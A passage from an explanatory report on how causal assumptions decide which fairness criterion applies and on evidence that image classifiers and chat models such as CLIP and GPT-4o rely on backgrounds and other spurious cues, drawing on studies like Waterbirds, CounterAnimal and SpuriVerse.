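| Selection on the label, features cause label | V → Y → T ← S | Equalised odds |
| Wrong labels (the hiring records) | V → Y* → Y ← S | Parity |
| Selection on the features (the bank's customers) | Y ← V → T ← S | Calibration, if the prediction is a probability |

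## Can the data show which causal model is right?

The right fairness criterion depends on the causal graph, so a developer needs to know which graph describes the data. Every graph implies certain independences, and a dataset that violates them rules the graph out. But several graphs can imply the same independences, and some of them require opposite remedies.

### What independence tests can rule out

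With enough data, independence tests narrow the possible graphs to a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. The chain A → B → C and the common-cause pattern A ← B → C belong to the same class, because both imply only A ⟂ C | B. The common-effect pattern A → B ← C belongs to a different class. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2025) explains that narrowing the graphs further requires interventions or additional assumptions.

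For the wolf photographs, tests can't separate a regional cause (V ← Y ← C → S) from a picture editor's selection (V ← Y → T ← S), because both imply that the view of the animal (V) is independent of the snow (S) given the species (Y). The ambiguity does no harm here, since both graphs lead to equalised odds. The graph for the helpful reviews implies a different independence, so a developer could distinguish it from these two if V were a column in the dataset. But a photograph is stored as pixels, and deciding which part of them the snow does not affect is a causal question.

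*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice between equivalent graphs can change a practical conclusion. The researchers used a program to infer causal graphs from US census data about income. It left the direction of two arrows open, including the one between gender and occupation. The researchers then generated artificial data from each of two possible graphs and trained classifiers with some features left out. They measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a high earner. Leaving out working hours and marital status raised the gap by 0.15 with one graph, while leaving out features always reduced it with the other, by up to 0.13.

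Equivalent graphs can in principle reproduce the same data exactly. If they had done so here, the classifiers would have behaved alike. The artificial datasets presumably differed because the researchers fitted simple linear formulas to each graph. The second graph also has an arrow from occupation to gender, which makes sense only if "gender" means gender as society perceives it.

### Two loan models with the same data

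*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves a stronger limit with two graphs that produce the same joint distribution of every variable, including the prediction. The graphs come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which used them to show that tests based on the label, the protected attribute and the prediction can't always identify discrimination. Kilbertus's doctoral thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), repeats the proof.

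The pair can describe a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Half the applicants belong to a group with S = 1 and half to a group with S = −1.

In the income model, S → income → Y, group membership (S) affects income, and only income affects repayment (Y). Income is measured on a scale that includes negative values, and the log-odds of repaying are twice the income. The best score is the applicant's income.

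In the record model, S → Y → record, group membership affects repayment by some other route. In the first group 88 per cent repay, and in the second 12 per cent. The applicant's financial record reflects only whether they are someone who repays: it follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on 1 for those who repay and on −1 for those who don't. The group and the record each contribute to the log-odds:

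ln [P(repays | S, record) / P(defaults | S, record)] = 2S + 2 × record = 2 × (record + S)

The best score is therefore the record plus S, which adds 1 to the record of each member of the first group and subtracts 1 from the record of each member of the second.

Now suppose income in the income model has the same distribution as this score. In the first group, 88 per cent of incomes come from a bell curve centred on 2 and 12 per cent from one centred on 0. In the second, 88 per cent come from a curve centred on −2 and 12 per cent from one centred on 0. The scores then have the same distribution in both models, and the chance of repaying at any given score is also the same. The other column matches too, because income minus S has the same distribution as the record.

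| | Applicant with S = 1 | Applicant with S = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of repaying | 73% | 73% |
| Income, if the income model is right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Record, if the record model is right | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If the income model is right, the bank treats two people with the same income alike, but if the record model is right, the second applicant needs a much better record to get the same score. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if S affects it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If income is resolving, the score in the income model contains no unwanted influence, but the score in the record model does, because it uses S directly.

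No criterion calculated from the joint distribution can distinguish the two models. In both, the score satisfies calibration and fails equalised odds. Correcting the score to meet equalised odds also gives the same numbers in both, but these are the record alone in the record model and income minus S in the income model. Under the income model, two people with the same income and the same chance of repaying therefore get different scores.

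The two graphs are not Markov equivalent, so the match requires a violation of faithfulness. In the record model, once the score is known, the effects of S have to cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that such a cancellation arises naturally when someone designs a predictor. The best possible score already contains everything that S reveals about the label, so the label is always independent of S given that score, as it would be if the score were the label's only direct cause.

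In practice, a bank would know whether a column held incomes or records. Hardt, Price and Srebro make the same qualification when they say that having the features as well doesn't help unless somebody attaches meaning to them or makes causal assumptions.

### Why every remedy needs a causal assumption

Jones and Glocker argue that all methods for reducing bias and all metrics for measuring it rely on causal assumptions. No predictive model can do best on every possible dataset, so the choice of model depends on what the data would look like without the unfair causal paths. But for any training set, one can construct opposing causal models that fit it equally well, with the same method appropriate under one and inappropriate under the other. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem.

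*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives pairs of medical examples in which the same table of images, groups and diagnoses could have different causes. Suppose that 30 per cent of the images from one group and 10 per cent of those from another show a disease. In one example, the images are brain scans, the disease is Alzheimer's and the groups differ in age. Age is a real risk factor, so the model should use it, and training that hides age would make the model less accurate. In the other example, the images show skin lesions, the groups differ in race and the gap comes from unequal access to healthcare. A model that learns this gap will give the wrong probabilities wherever access is equal.

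The argument applies more clearly to remedies than to measurements. Without a causal model, anyone can still count how often a classifier accepts men and women, but they make a causal assumption when they call the difference unfair or try to remove it. Jones and colleagues also allow that a field whose datasets all had the same known causal structure might be able to develop a standard set of methods.

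### Changing the background and leaving the animal

A developer can change the background of a photograph without changing the animal, then run the classifier again. If the answer changes, the classifier was using the background. This test would detect even the classifier that combines snow with the photograph's file number, which satisfies parity and equalised odds. The test assumes that the edit changed only the background, but real snow also reflects light onto the animal and hides its feet.

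To find out why snow and wolves go together in the collection, an experimenter would have to intervene before anybody chose the photographs, rather than edit the finished ones. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two variables, each 0 or 1, in a dataset that contains only cases where they are equal. If an experimenter always sets the first to 0, the second will also be 0 in every case that enters the dataset. If a hidden common cause had made them equal instead, the second would be 0 only half the time.

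In the wolf example, the experiment would put artificial snow under every animal. If the association came from an editor who accepts only wolves in snow and huskies without it, all the accepted photographs would then show wolves. If it came from the region, half the photographs would still show huskies. Carey and colleagues also prove that no experiment on the observed variables can distinguish some pairs of graphs.

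Nobody can assign an applicant a different race for an experiment. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore suggest intervening on proxies, such as the name on an application. They also warn that ordinary data can give the wrong size for a proxy's effect. Suppose that a proxy P and a feature X follow

P = S + noise, X = S + 0.5 P + noise

where S and the noise in P both have a variance of 1. A regression of X on P gives a slope of 1, because S raises both. An experimenter who set P directly would find the true effect, 0.5. A developer who corrected X with the regression slope would subtract twice too much.

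Independence tests and interventions can also check each other. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), which collects spurious correlations in the memory of AI agents, counts a correlation as spurious only if it disappears both in a conditional independence test and in an experiment that holds the suspected common cause constant.

### Comparing several places

Data from several places can reveal which associations are unstable. Suppose that in one country 95 per cent of wolves and 5 per cent of huskies stand in snow, and in another the figures are 70 and 30 per cent. Snow adds ln 19, or about 2.9, to the log-odds that the animal is a wolf in the first country, and ln(70/30), or about 0.85, in the second. The view of the animal contributes ln 9 in both. A developer who compares the two countries can see that snow is the unreliable cue. If snow had the same frequencies in both, even unlimited photographs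 from them would not reveal this.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out how much variation is enough. They assume that the stable features have the same relation to the label in every environment, that this relation is linear, and that all variables follow bell curves. In the case they analyse most closely, where each environment ties the spurious features to the label with a different strength, one more environment than there are spurious features is generally enough to identify the stable ones. One such feature needs two environments, and ten need eleven, although fewer may do if the features change together in a known way. The number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

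k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

where d is the number of features, k the number of stable ones, E the number of environments, and γ the size of the differences between them. Halving the differences means collecting four times as many examples.

In simulations, a method found 20 per cent of the stable features when γ was 0.1 and 100 per cent when γ was 0.6. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised the share found from 70 to 100 per cent.

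The results on real photographs are harder to interpret. For pictures of birds on land or water, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 68 per cent with a "low diversity" version of the data and 84 per cent with a "high diversity" one. But the high-diversity version also had no overall correlation between bird and background, and the absence of that correlation would help any classifier.

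An association that is stable across places may still be spurious. If the same picture editor chose the photographs in both countries, snow would look as reliable a cue to the label as the animal itself.

### When the search would take too long

Even if the data determine which features are stable, a computer may not be able to find them in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets in which a single combination of features predicts the label in every environment. An exhaustive search finds it with a manageable number of examples, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Finding 4 stable features among 20 means checking 4,845 sets, while finding 40 among 200 means checking about 2 × 10⁴².

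Zhou and colleagues prove that any fast method for these datasets, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, could also be used to find a hidden combination of a few features that predicts a label. They assume that this second problem is hard, so their result depends on that assumption. The assumption is similar to a well-known conjecture about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network, but they don't claim that it follows from that conjecture. The result also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that typical datasets are this difficult.

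They list several situations where fast methods do work, for example when the spurious features' correlations with the label visibly change between environments while the stable features' correlations don't. They think the bird photographs roughly fit this description, and snow behind wolves probably would too. Subtle cues spread over many features may be harder to handle. In simulations built to contain many misleading features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

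### Asking how the data were collected

The people who made a dataset can easily answer some questions that can't be answered from the data alone. A picture editor can say whether they preferred photos of wolves in snow, and clinic staff can say which patients they turned away. The rate of disease among people who never reached a clinic would also help to distinguish unequal access from a real difference in risk.

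Jones and colleagues turn this into three steps. A developer first identifies whether the disparity is one of prevalence, presentation or annotation. The developer then decides, with help from a medical ethicist, whether each difference should persist where the model will be used, and only then chooses a method and a metric. Jones and colleagues also call on publishers of medical images to disclose how they collected and selected the images, because developers can otherwise only guess at the causal graph.

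Such knowledge rarely settles everything. *Causal Humility* (2026) points out that variables such as education, occupation and neighbourhood can have different interpretations depending on the social context and the fairness question. A developer may therefore still have several plausible graphs, or one plausible graph and doubts about the labels.

### How far a fairness measurement could be wrong

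Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a conclusion could change if an assumption behind it were false. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, apply it to fairness measurements. The user draws a causal graph that includes the suspected fault, such as wrong labels, and sets a limit δ on its size, such as 5 per cent of labels. A program then searches all the causal models that fit the graph, the data and the limit, and finds the lowest and highest values that the fairness measure could have:

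min Q(C) ≤ true value ≤ max Q(C), for all models C in M(δ)

Here Q is the fairness measure and M(δ) is the set of models that fit. Repeating this with larger values of δ shows how bad the fault can get before the range is too wide to be useful.

The range can widen quickly when few people are labelled suitable. Suppose that a classifier assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women. In each group, 100 people are labelled suitable and the classifier accepts 90 of them, so the measured gap is zero. Now suppose that up to 50 labels in each group are wrong, which is 5 per cent of the group but half the number labelled suitable. If 50 rejected women who were labelled unsuitable were actually suitable, the classifier accepted only 90 of 150 suitable women, or 60 per cent. If the 10 rejected men who were labelled suitable were actually unsuitable, it accepted all 90 suitable men. The true gap could therefore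 be as large as 40 percentage points.

Fawkes and colleagues trained a classifier to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records. They then calculated how large the violation of equalised odds could be if up to 5 per cent of the labels were wrong and up to 5 per cent of the population were missing from the data. The upper limit was the highest value the measure can take. The true violation may be much smaller, but if faults of that size are plausible, the measurement alone can't rule out even the most extreme unfairness.

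Statistical parity was the most robust measure across 14 datasets, as expected, because it doesn't use labels, but that robustness doesn't make it the right criterion for a given causal graph.

Kilbertus's thesis develops similar tools for a different fault, a hidden common cause that the assumed graph omits. The tools calculate how unfair a predictor could be because of this omission, even if it is counterfactually fair according to the assumed graph. The thesis applies them to data on law students and to a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service.

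Extra assumptions can make the range much narrower. Fawkes and colleagues analysed a classifier trained on the COMPAS data, where the label records only the new offences that came to light. They assumed that every recorded offence happened, and that among people of the same race who reoffended, those who were caught had the same predictions on average as those who were not. Under these assumptions, the measured share of reoffenders whom the classifier misses equals the true share, however many offences go unrecorded. If the police were more likely to catch people whom the classifier rates as high-risk, the second assumption would fail and the measured share would be too low. Fawkes and colleagues therefore recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible and then adding others, to see which ones a reassuring result depends on.

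## Where has a background been shown to drive the classification of photographs?

Ribeiro and colleagues built their husky and wolf classifier to fail, but researchers have since tested classifiers trained for ordinary purposes. These tests often change the background of a photograph and keep the object. Many of the classifiers rely on the background, although some well-known estimates of how much they rely on it are too high.

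### A famous story without a source

The famous story of a neural network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks probably never happened. In a common version, the network classifies every held-out photograph correctly but fails on new ones, because the photographer took the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and those without tanks on a sunny day. The day of the shoot would then be a common cause of the weather and the label.

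Some of the retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* put the tanks in sunshine and others under cloud. In one, the network learned the angle of the shadows, and in another, the difference in how two rolls of film were developed. None of them can be traced to an original report. The earliest printed version in the collection, an article from 1992, already calls the story a "legend", as *Detecting Tanks* also points out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who co-wrote the article, retold the story in a book that year without using the word "legend".

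The search did find a real tank classifier, which Laveen Kanal and colleagues at Philco-Ford built in 1962 and 1963 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the army to make the final reports secret. Neither his recollection nor the team's 1964 paper mentions a failure, and the team had already considered how to correct for differences in brightness. The essay's best guess is that the story began at a conference in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Later retellings turned his suggestion into a result.

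### Animals in unfamiliar places

Camera traps provide better evidence. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shots. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, with 15 kinds of animal. The researchers trained an Inception network on pictures from ten places, then tested it on pictures taken at the same places on other days and on pictures from nine new places.

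| Share of animals misclassified | Same places | New places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Every place has its own mix of species, so the place is a common cause of the background and the label. A classifier that recognises a particular bush can use it to guess which animals are likely. The two sets of test pictures had a similar mix of species overall, so Beery and colleagues don't think a change in the mix explains the extra errors.

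The background outside the crop can explain at most part of the gap. Cropping halved the gap, from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error rate at new places was still more than twice the rate at places seen in training. A rectangular crop leaves some background around the animal, and the places also differed in lighting, camera type and viewpoint. The same individual animals may also have returned to the same cameras. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a classifier does at a new place, and the background accounts for an unknown part of that difference.

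Beery and colleagues also gave three pictures of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It correctly labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99 per cent confidence, but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for either picture of cows on a beach. Three pictures can only illustrate the problem. *WildIng* (2026) combines the camera-trap data with pictures from the African savanna to test whether a model trained in one region works in another.

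### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, long used to train and compare image classifiers. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks they trained on the backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing, so the backgrounds contain a lot of information about the label.

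The researchers pasted objects onto new backgrounds to find out whether ordinary classifiers use this information. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, which could confuse a classifier whatever the background. They therefore made two versions of each test picture, one with a background from another picture of the same class and one with a background from a random class. Both versions have pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy shows the effect of the background.

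The difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on the whole of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the larger number of classes or the larger amount of data made the first group less dependent on backgrounds, but found no evidence for either explanation. More accurate networks generally lost less accuracy when the background changed, although they could also be better at classifying images from the background alone.

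In the same paper, 87.5 per cent of the objects could be misclassified with the right choice of background. This is a worst case, because an object counts if any one of the many available backgrounds makes the network predict the background's class. The differences of 6 to 22 points are a better guide to the typical effect of an unusual background.

Xiao and colleagues did not trace how each background became tied to its label. Some ties come from nature. Fish live in water, for example, so in causal terms the arrow runs from the label to the background. Others come from how the pictures were selected. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a method that alters a picture until a classifier is more confident that it belongs to a chosen class. When the chosen class was "bee", the method produced flowers instead of a bee for two networks. Bees visit flowers, and in most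 photographs the flower is much larger than the bee. The same paper attributes the misleading cues for tench (a freshwater fish), white sharks and Granny Smith apples to the choice of training pictures.

A cue can come from outside the photographed scene. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, which appeared on some of the horse pictures in its training set. This is also a case of selection, because whoever collected the training set took some of the horse pictures from a source that tagged its photographs.

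### How common are accidental cues?

The husky and wolf experiment could not show how often ordinary data collection ties a cue to a label. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) give a rough estimate for ImageNet in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. For each of the 1,000 classes, they took the five visual features in a trained network that were most useful for predicting the class. Five online workers then looked at examples of each feature and decided whether it was part of the object, a separate object or the background.

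The majority judged 630 of the 5,000 features not to be part of the object. Of the classes, 357 had at least one such feature, and 15 had only such features among their five. These counts depend on the network that supplied the features, and another network might have relied on different ones. Examining more than five features per class would probably have raised the number of affected classes.

These judgments also depend on the task. A feature that responded to mountains was spurious for the classes "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot", but essential for "valley" and "volcano". A feature outside the object can even help to identify it. Singla and colleagues point out that the glare of a flame may hide a matchstick, and the flame is then the best evidence that a matchstick is present.

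Another way to measure reliance on such cues is to test a classifier on pictures that contain the cue but not the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) compares a classifier's scores for these pictures with its scores for real pictures of the class. It reports the AUC, which here is the probability that a random real picture of the class scores higher than a random picture without the object. One network that classified 86.2 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly had an average AUC of about 0.86, so the picture without the object scored higher in roughly one pair out of seven. More accurate networks tended to do better on this test.

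### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In the cases so far, nobody controlled how strongly the background was tied to the label. Sagawa and other researchers controlled this in Waterbirds, a dataset they built in 2019 by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes of water or land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training pictures, the researchers placed most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land, so the tie between background and label comes entirely from their selection rule.

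With two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four figures:

worst-group accuracy = min P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, S = s), over all labels y and backgrounds s

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives an example with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. To classify a picture without further training, CLIP turns the picture and a set of phrases, such as "a photo of a waterbird", into lists of numbers and selects the phrase whose list is most similar to the picture's.

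| CLIP's accuracy | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

The worst-group accuracy is 70.1 per cent, for waterbirds on land. The average accuracy depends on how common each combination of bird and background is. It would be 87 per cent if all four combinations were equally common, and 93 per cent if the two kinds of bird were equally common and 95 per cent of each had its usual background. In the second case, a classifier that used only the background would have an average accuracy of 95 per cent but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

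Both columns contain the same birds, so the 18-point difference for waterbirds can't come from their poses or how clearly they are visible. CLIP had not learned from the Waterbirds training pictures, so it must have learned to associate waterbirds with water elsewhere, presumably from photographs on the web, where habitat and photographers' choices connect the two.

Other versions of CLIP did better. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report worst-group accuracies of 72.9 per cent for one version and 83.6 per cent for a larger one. Many developers use CLIP only to turn pictures into numbers, then train a simple classifier on those numbers with their own data. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found that such classifiers are more vulnerable to a dataset's spurious correlations than CLIP with text phrases. This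 is to be expected, because the classifier learns whatever predicts the dataset's labels, while the phrases are not fitted to the dataset.

### Polar bears on snow and on grass

Pasted birds look artificial, so Wang, Lin and colleagues built a test from real photographs for *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024). They downloaded animal pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, removed the unclear ones and labelled each background by hand. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal. Each kind has an "easy" group of photographs with one background and a "hard" group with another. In total, there are 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table shows how often one version of CLIP chose the right animal from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

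| Animal | Easy group | Hard group |
|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow: 97.6% | Grass: 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water: 93.6% | Earth: 68.9% |
| Vulture | Sky: 87.8% | Tree: 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth: 56.9% | Hand: 17.0% |

Wang and colleagues used this same version of CLIP to choose the groups. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds, and then took the backgrounds with the highest and lowest accuracy. Some of those differences will have been due to chance and would not recur in another model. Over the whole dataset, that CLIP model was 30 points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. For three models with the same architecture but other training data, the gap was only 22 to 24 points. Their training data may explain part of the smaller gap, but the selection probably explains some of it too.

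Even so, every version of CLIP did worse on the hard photographs. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among those trained on the same set of two billion images, it was 20 points for a smaller model and 11 for the largest. With model size fixed, increasing the training data from 400 million images to two billion of the same kind reduced the gap only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. With a more carefully filtered set of two billion, it was 14.4. The small effect of adding similar data fits the causal account, because more photographs from the same biased source contain the same association.

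Classifiers trained on ImageNet were less affected than CLIP. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP has its own biases, which tests designed around ImageNet had missed. But a test made from one kind of model's weaknesses tends to favour other kinds, so the comparison does not show that ImageNet classifiers generally rely less on backgrounds.

### Does the gap come from the background?

CounterAnimal compares photographs of different individual animals, so more than the background can vary. A vulture in the sky has its wings spread, while one in a tree may have them folded and partly hidden by branches. If the hard photographs also show the animals less clearly, a classifier that ignored backgrounds would still do worse on them.

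Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting out the animals, placing them on a plain grey background and enlarging them to fill the picture. CLIP's gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of the gap therefore remained after the scene was removed, which is good evidence that the original gap overstates CLIP's reliance on the background.

Their software split each picture into several regions, and they picked the region to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label. This isn't possible in practice, where the label is unknown. But when they picked the region without using the label, the gap was 8.8 points, so this choice hardly affects the conclusion. The enlargement is a bigger complication, because if the animals in the hard photographs were smaller, enlarging them would have narrowed the gap for a reason unrelated to the background. The background could then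 account for even less than the 6.5 points by which the gap narrowed.

A second experiment used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline of the object along with the whole picture. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is weaker evidence because AlphaCLIP still receives the background and may keep using it.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They hid groups of similar patches from CLIP, recorded how much each group contributed to its answer, and counted an error as background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. The background accounted for about 6 per cent of the errors in the easy group and 7 per cent in the hard group, or roughly 2 and 3.4 per cent of the photographs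 in each. Background-driven errors therefore account for less than 2 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two error rates. In most of the other errors, CLIP confused the animal with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah.

This method probably underestimates the background's role. In the worked example with wolves and huskies, the snow and the animal each contribute to the log-odds. Similarly, snow behind a polar bear may lead the model to choose "polar bear" over another bear. On grass, the model may choose the wrong bear while relying mostly on the animal's body. Agarwal and colleagues would count this error as a confusion between similar animals, although snow would have prevented it.

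A follow-up experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also suggests a larger role for the background. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put every object into 20 different scenes, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. CLIP's accuracy was an average of 24 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. For some classes it hardly changed, and for others it fell by more than 50 points. In a survey, people gave the edited pictures an average of 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object, according to a supplement. Part of the fall in accuracy may still be due to the editing, since the original photographs were unedited. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by also pasting every object onto a matching background.

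Researchers still use CounterAnimal to test for background bias. For example, *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) includes it and Waterbirds among its datasets for testing methods that remove a bias from a model.

### How unusual does the scene have to be?

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) avoid CounterAnimal's main weakness by putting cut-out objects into many different scenes. They removed the original objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes, and pasted in objects from 918 classes. A bird can appear in a scene that originally contained another bird, a dog or a television.

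They needed a measure of how far an object is from its new scene. The last layer of an image classifier holds a list of coefficients for each class, and similar classes tend to have similar lists. If u and v are the lists for the inserted object's class and for the class of the scene's original object, the distance is

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

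They tested 35 models, including ImageNet classifiers and CLIP. Every model became less accurate as the distance grew, with a drop of about 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairs. Since all these pictures are composites, pasted edges can't explain the trend. The trend also remained after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position and for differences between individual objects and scenes.

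A measure taken from classifiers might reproduce their mistakes, so Bersch and colleagues repeated the analysis with distances from networks trained without ImageNet's labels. They found the same decline. Distances based on a dictionary-like hierarchy of words gave a different curve. The relevant similarity is therefore how alike the classes look to a classifier, which a verbal definition may not capture.

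The effect also varied around the average from scene to scene. Natural scenes usually made distant objects harder to recognise, while some scenes, more often those of human surroundings, made them easier. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes create stronger expectations because they look more alike, an explanation that would also fit snow.

They also looked inside one network for the cause of the errors. It divides a picture into small patches and combines information from all of them into one answer. In some of the misclassified pictures, many individual patches indicated the right object, but the combined answer was wrong. Using the patches again to re-rank the possible answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points. The researchers measured this on the same pictures they had used to develop the procedure, so the gain on new pictures may be smaller. The improvement still suggests that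 the network had sometimes detected the object, but that signals from the scene outweighed it in the combined answer.

### Questions that misled GPT-4o

Chat models that accept pictures can answer open questions, so they might rely on many kinds of cues besides backgrounds. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in the mistakes of one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one of their examples, a picture of a person holding an umbrella in sunshine may lead a model to answer that it is raining.

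The benchmark SpuriVerse consists of 124 multiple-choice questions about pictures, each with a different kind of spurious correlation, and generated pictures that contain the suspected cue. To build it, the researchers gave GPT-4o 55,911 questions, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then prompted GPT-4o to identify which of these errors came from a spurious correlation. It flagged 1,717, and human reviewers agreed with 194 of them. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten new pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

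Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Original 124 pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

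The best score on the original pictures was 37.9 per cent, and the best by a model whose weights are not public was 37.1 per cent. Both are lower than random guessing would score. Much of the reason is how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 200 that the first model got wrong. The first model would score zero on these if it gave the same answers again. The second would still score 80 per cent if its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, and less if they were related.

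GPT-4o's 15.3 per cent therefore does not measure how often cues mislead it. The figure is above zero presumably because the model's answers vary between attempts. The 124 questions are 0.2 per cent of those the researchers started with, and about 1 per cent of GPT-4o's errors. Cues may well cause a larger share of its errors, since the filters were strict and GPT-4o had to identify the errors itself.

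The other models answered 64 to 85 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, but no more than 38 per cent of the questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. Their mistakes must be strongly related to GPT-4o's, and scores below chance suggest that they tended to choose the same wrong answers. Shared training material from the web could explain this, but nobody has traced how these 124 cues became associated with the answers.

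The generated pictures give a fairer test, because GPT-4o had not already failed on them. Even on these, no model got more than 51.5 per cent right. Comparing this with the scores on ordinary questions could overstate the effect of the cues, since the questions may also be harder for other reasons. A comparison with generated pictures that lack the cue would isolate its effect. Backgrounds are also only one kind of cue in the collection, and the two largest categories, which together make up 70 per cent of it, are objects that dominate the picture and objects that usually appear together.

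Warning the models helped somewhat. Instructing GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them raised its score on the original pictures from 16 to 42 per cent. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, helped more. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the correlations and tested it on correlations it had not seen. Its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 35.2 to 78.4 per cent.

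Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can learn to ignore misleading cues in general. But the same model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2 to 67.2 per cent. In the fine-tuning examples, the answer the cue suggests is always wrong, so a model could also improve by learning to avoid the most obvious answer. This new shortcut would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing ordinary questions into the training gave a compromise, with accuracy of 64.8 per cent on the original pictures and 74.5 per cent on ordinary questions.

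### Newer chat models

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests more recent chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on pictures altered to contradict what a viewer would expect. Some questions are about whether something is present, and others are about how many there are. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the altered pictures.

| Model | Is it present? | How many are there? |
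|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-VL, smaller version | 31.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, larger version | 74.4 | 13.0 |

When counting, GPT-5 gave the number that would normally have been right in 84.5 per cent of its answers, and nearly all its mistakes were of this kind. The larger Qwen model was much better than the smaller one at detecting whether something was present but no better at counting, so size alone does not remove the problem.

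Such questions test many kinds of expectations, so the results are only indirect evidence about backgrounds. A researcher could test the effect of backgrounds more directly with Bersch and colleagues' pictures, by showing a chat model the same object in a likely and an unlikely scene and comparing the answers.

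## Has the same fault been found in medical images?

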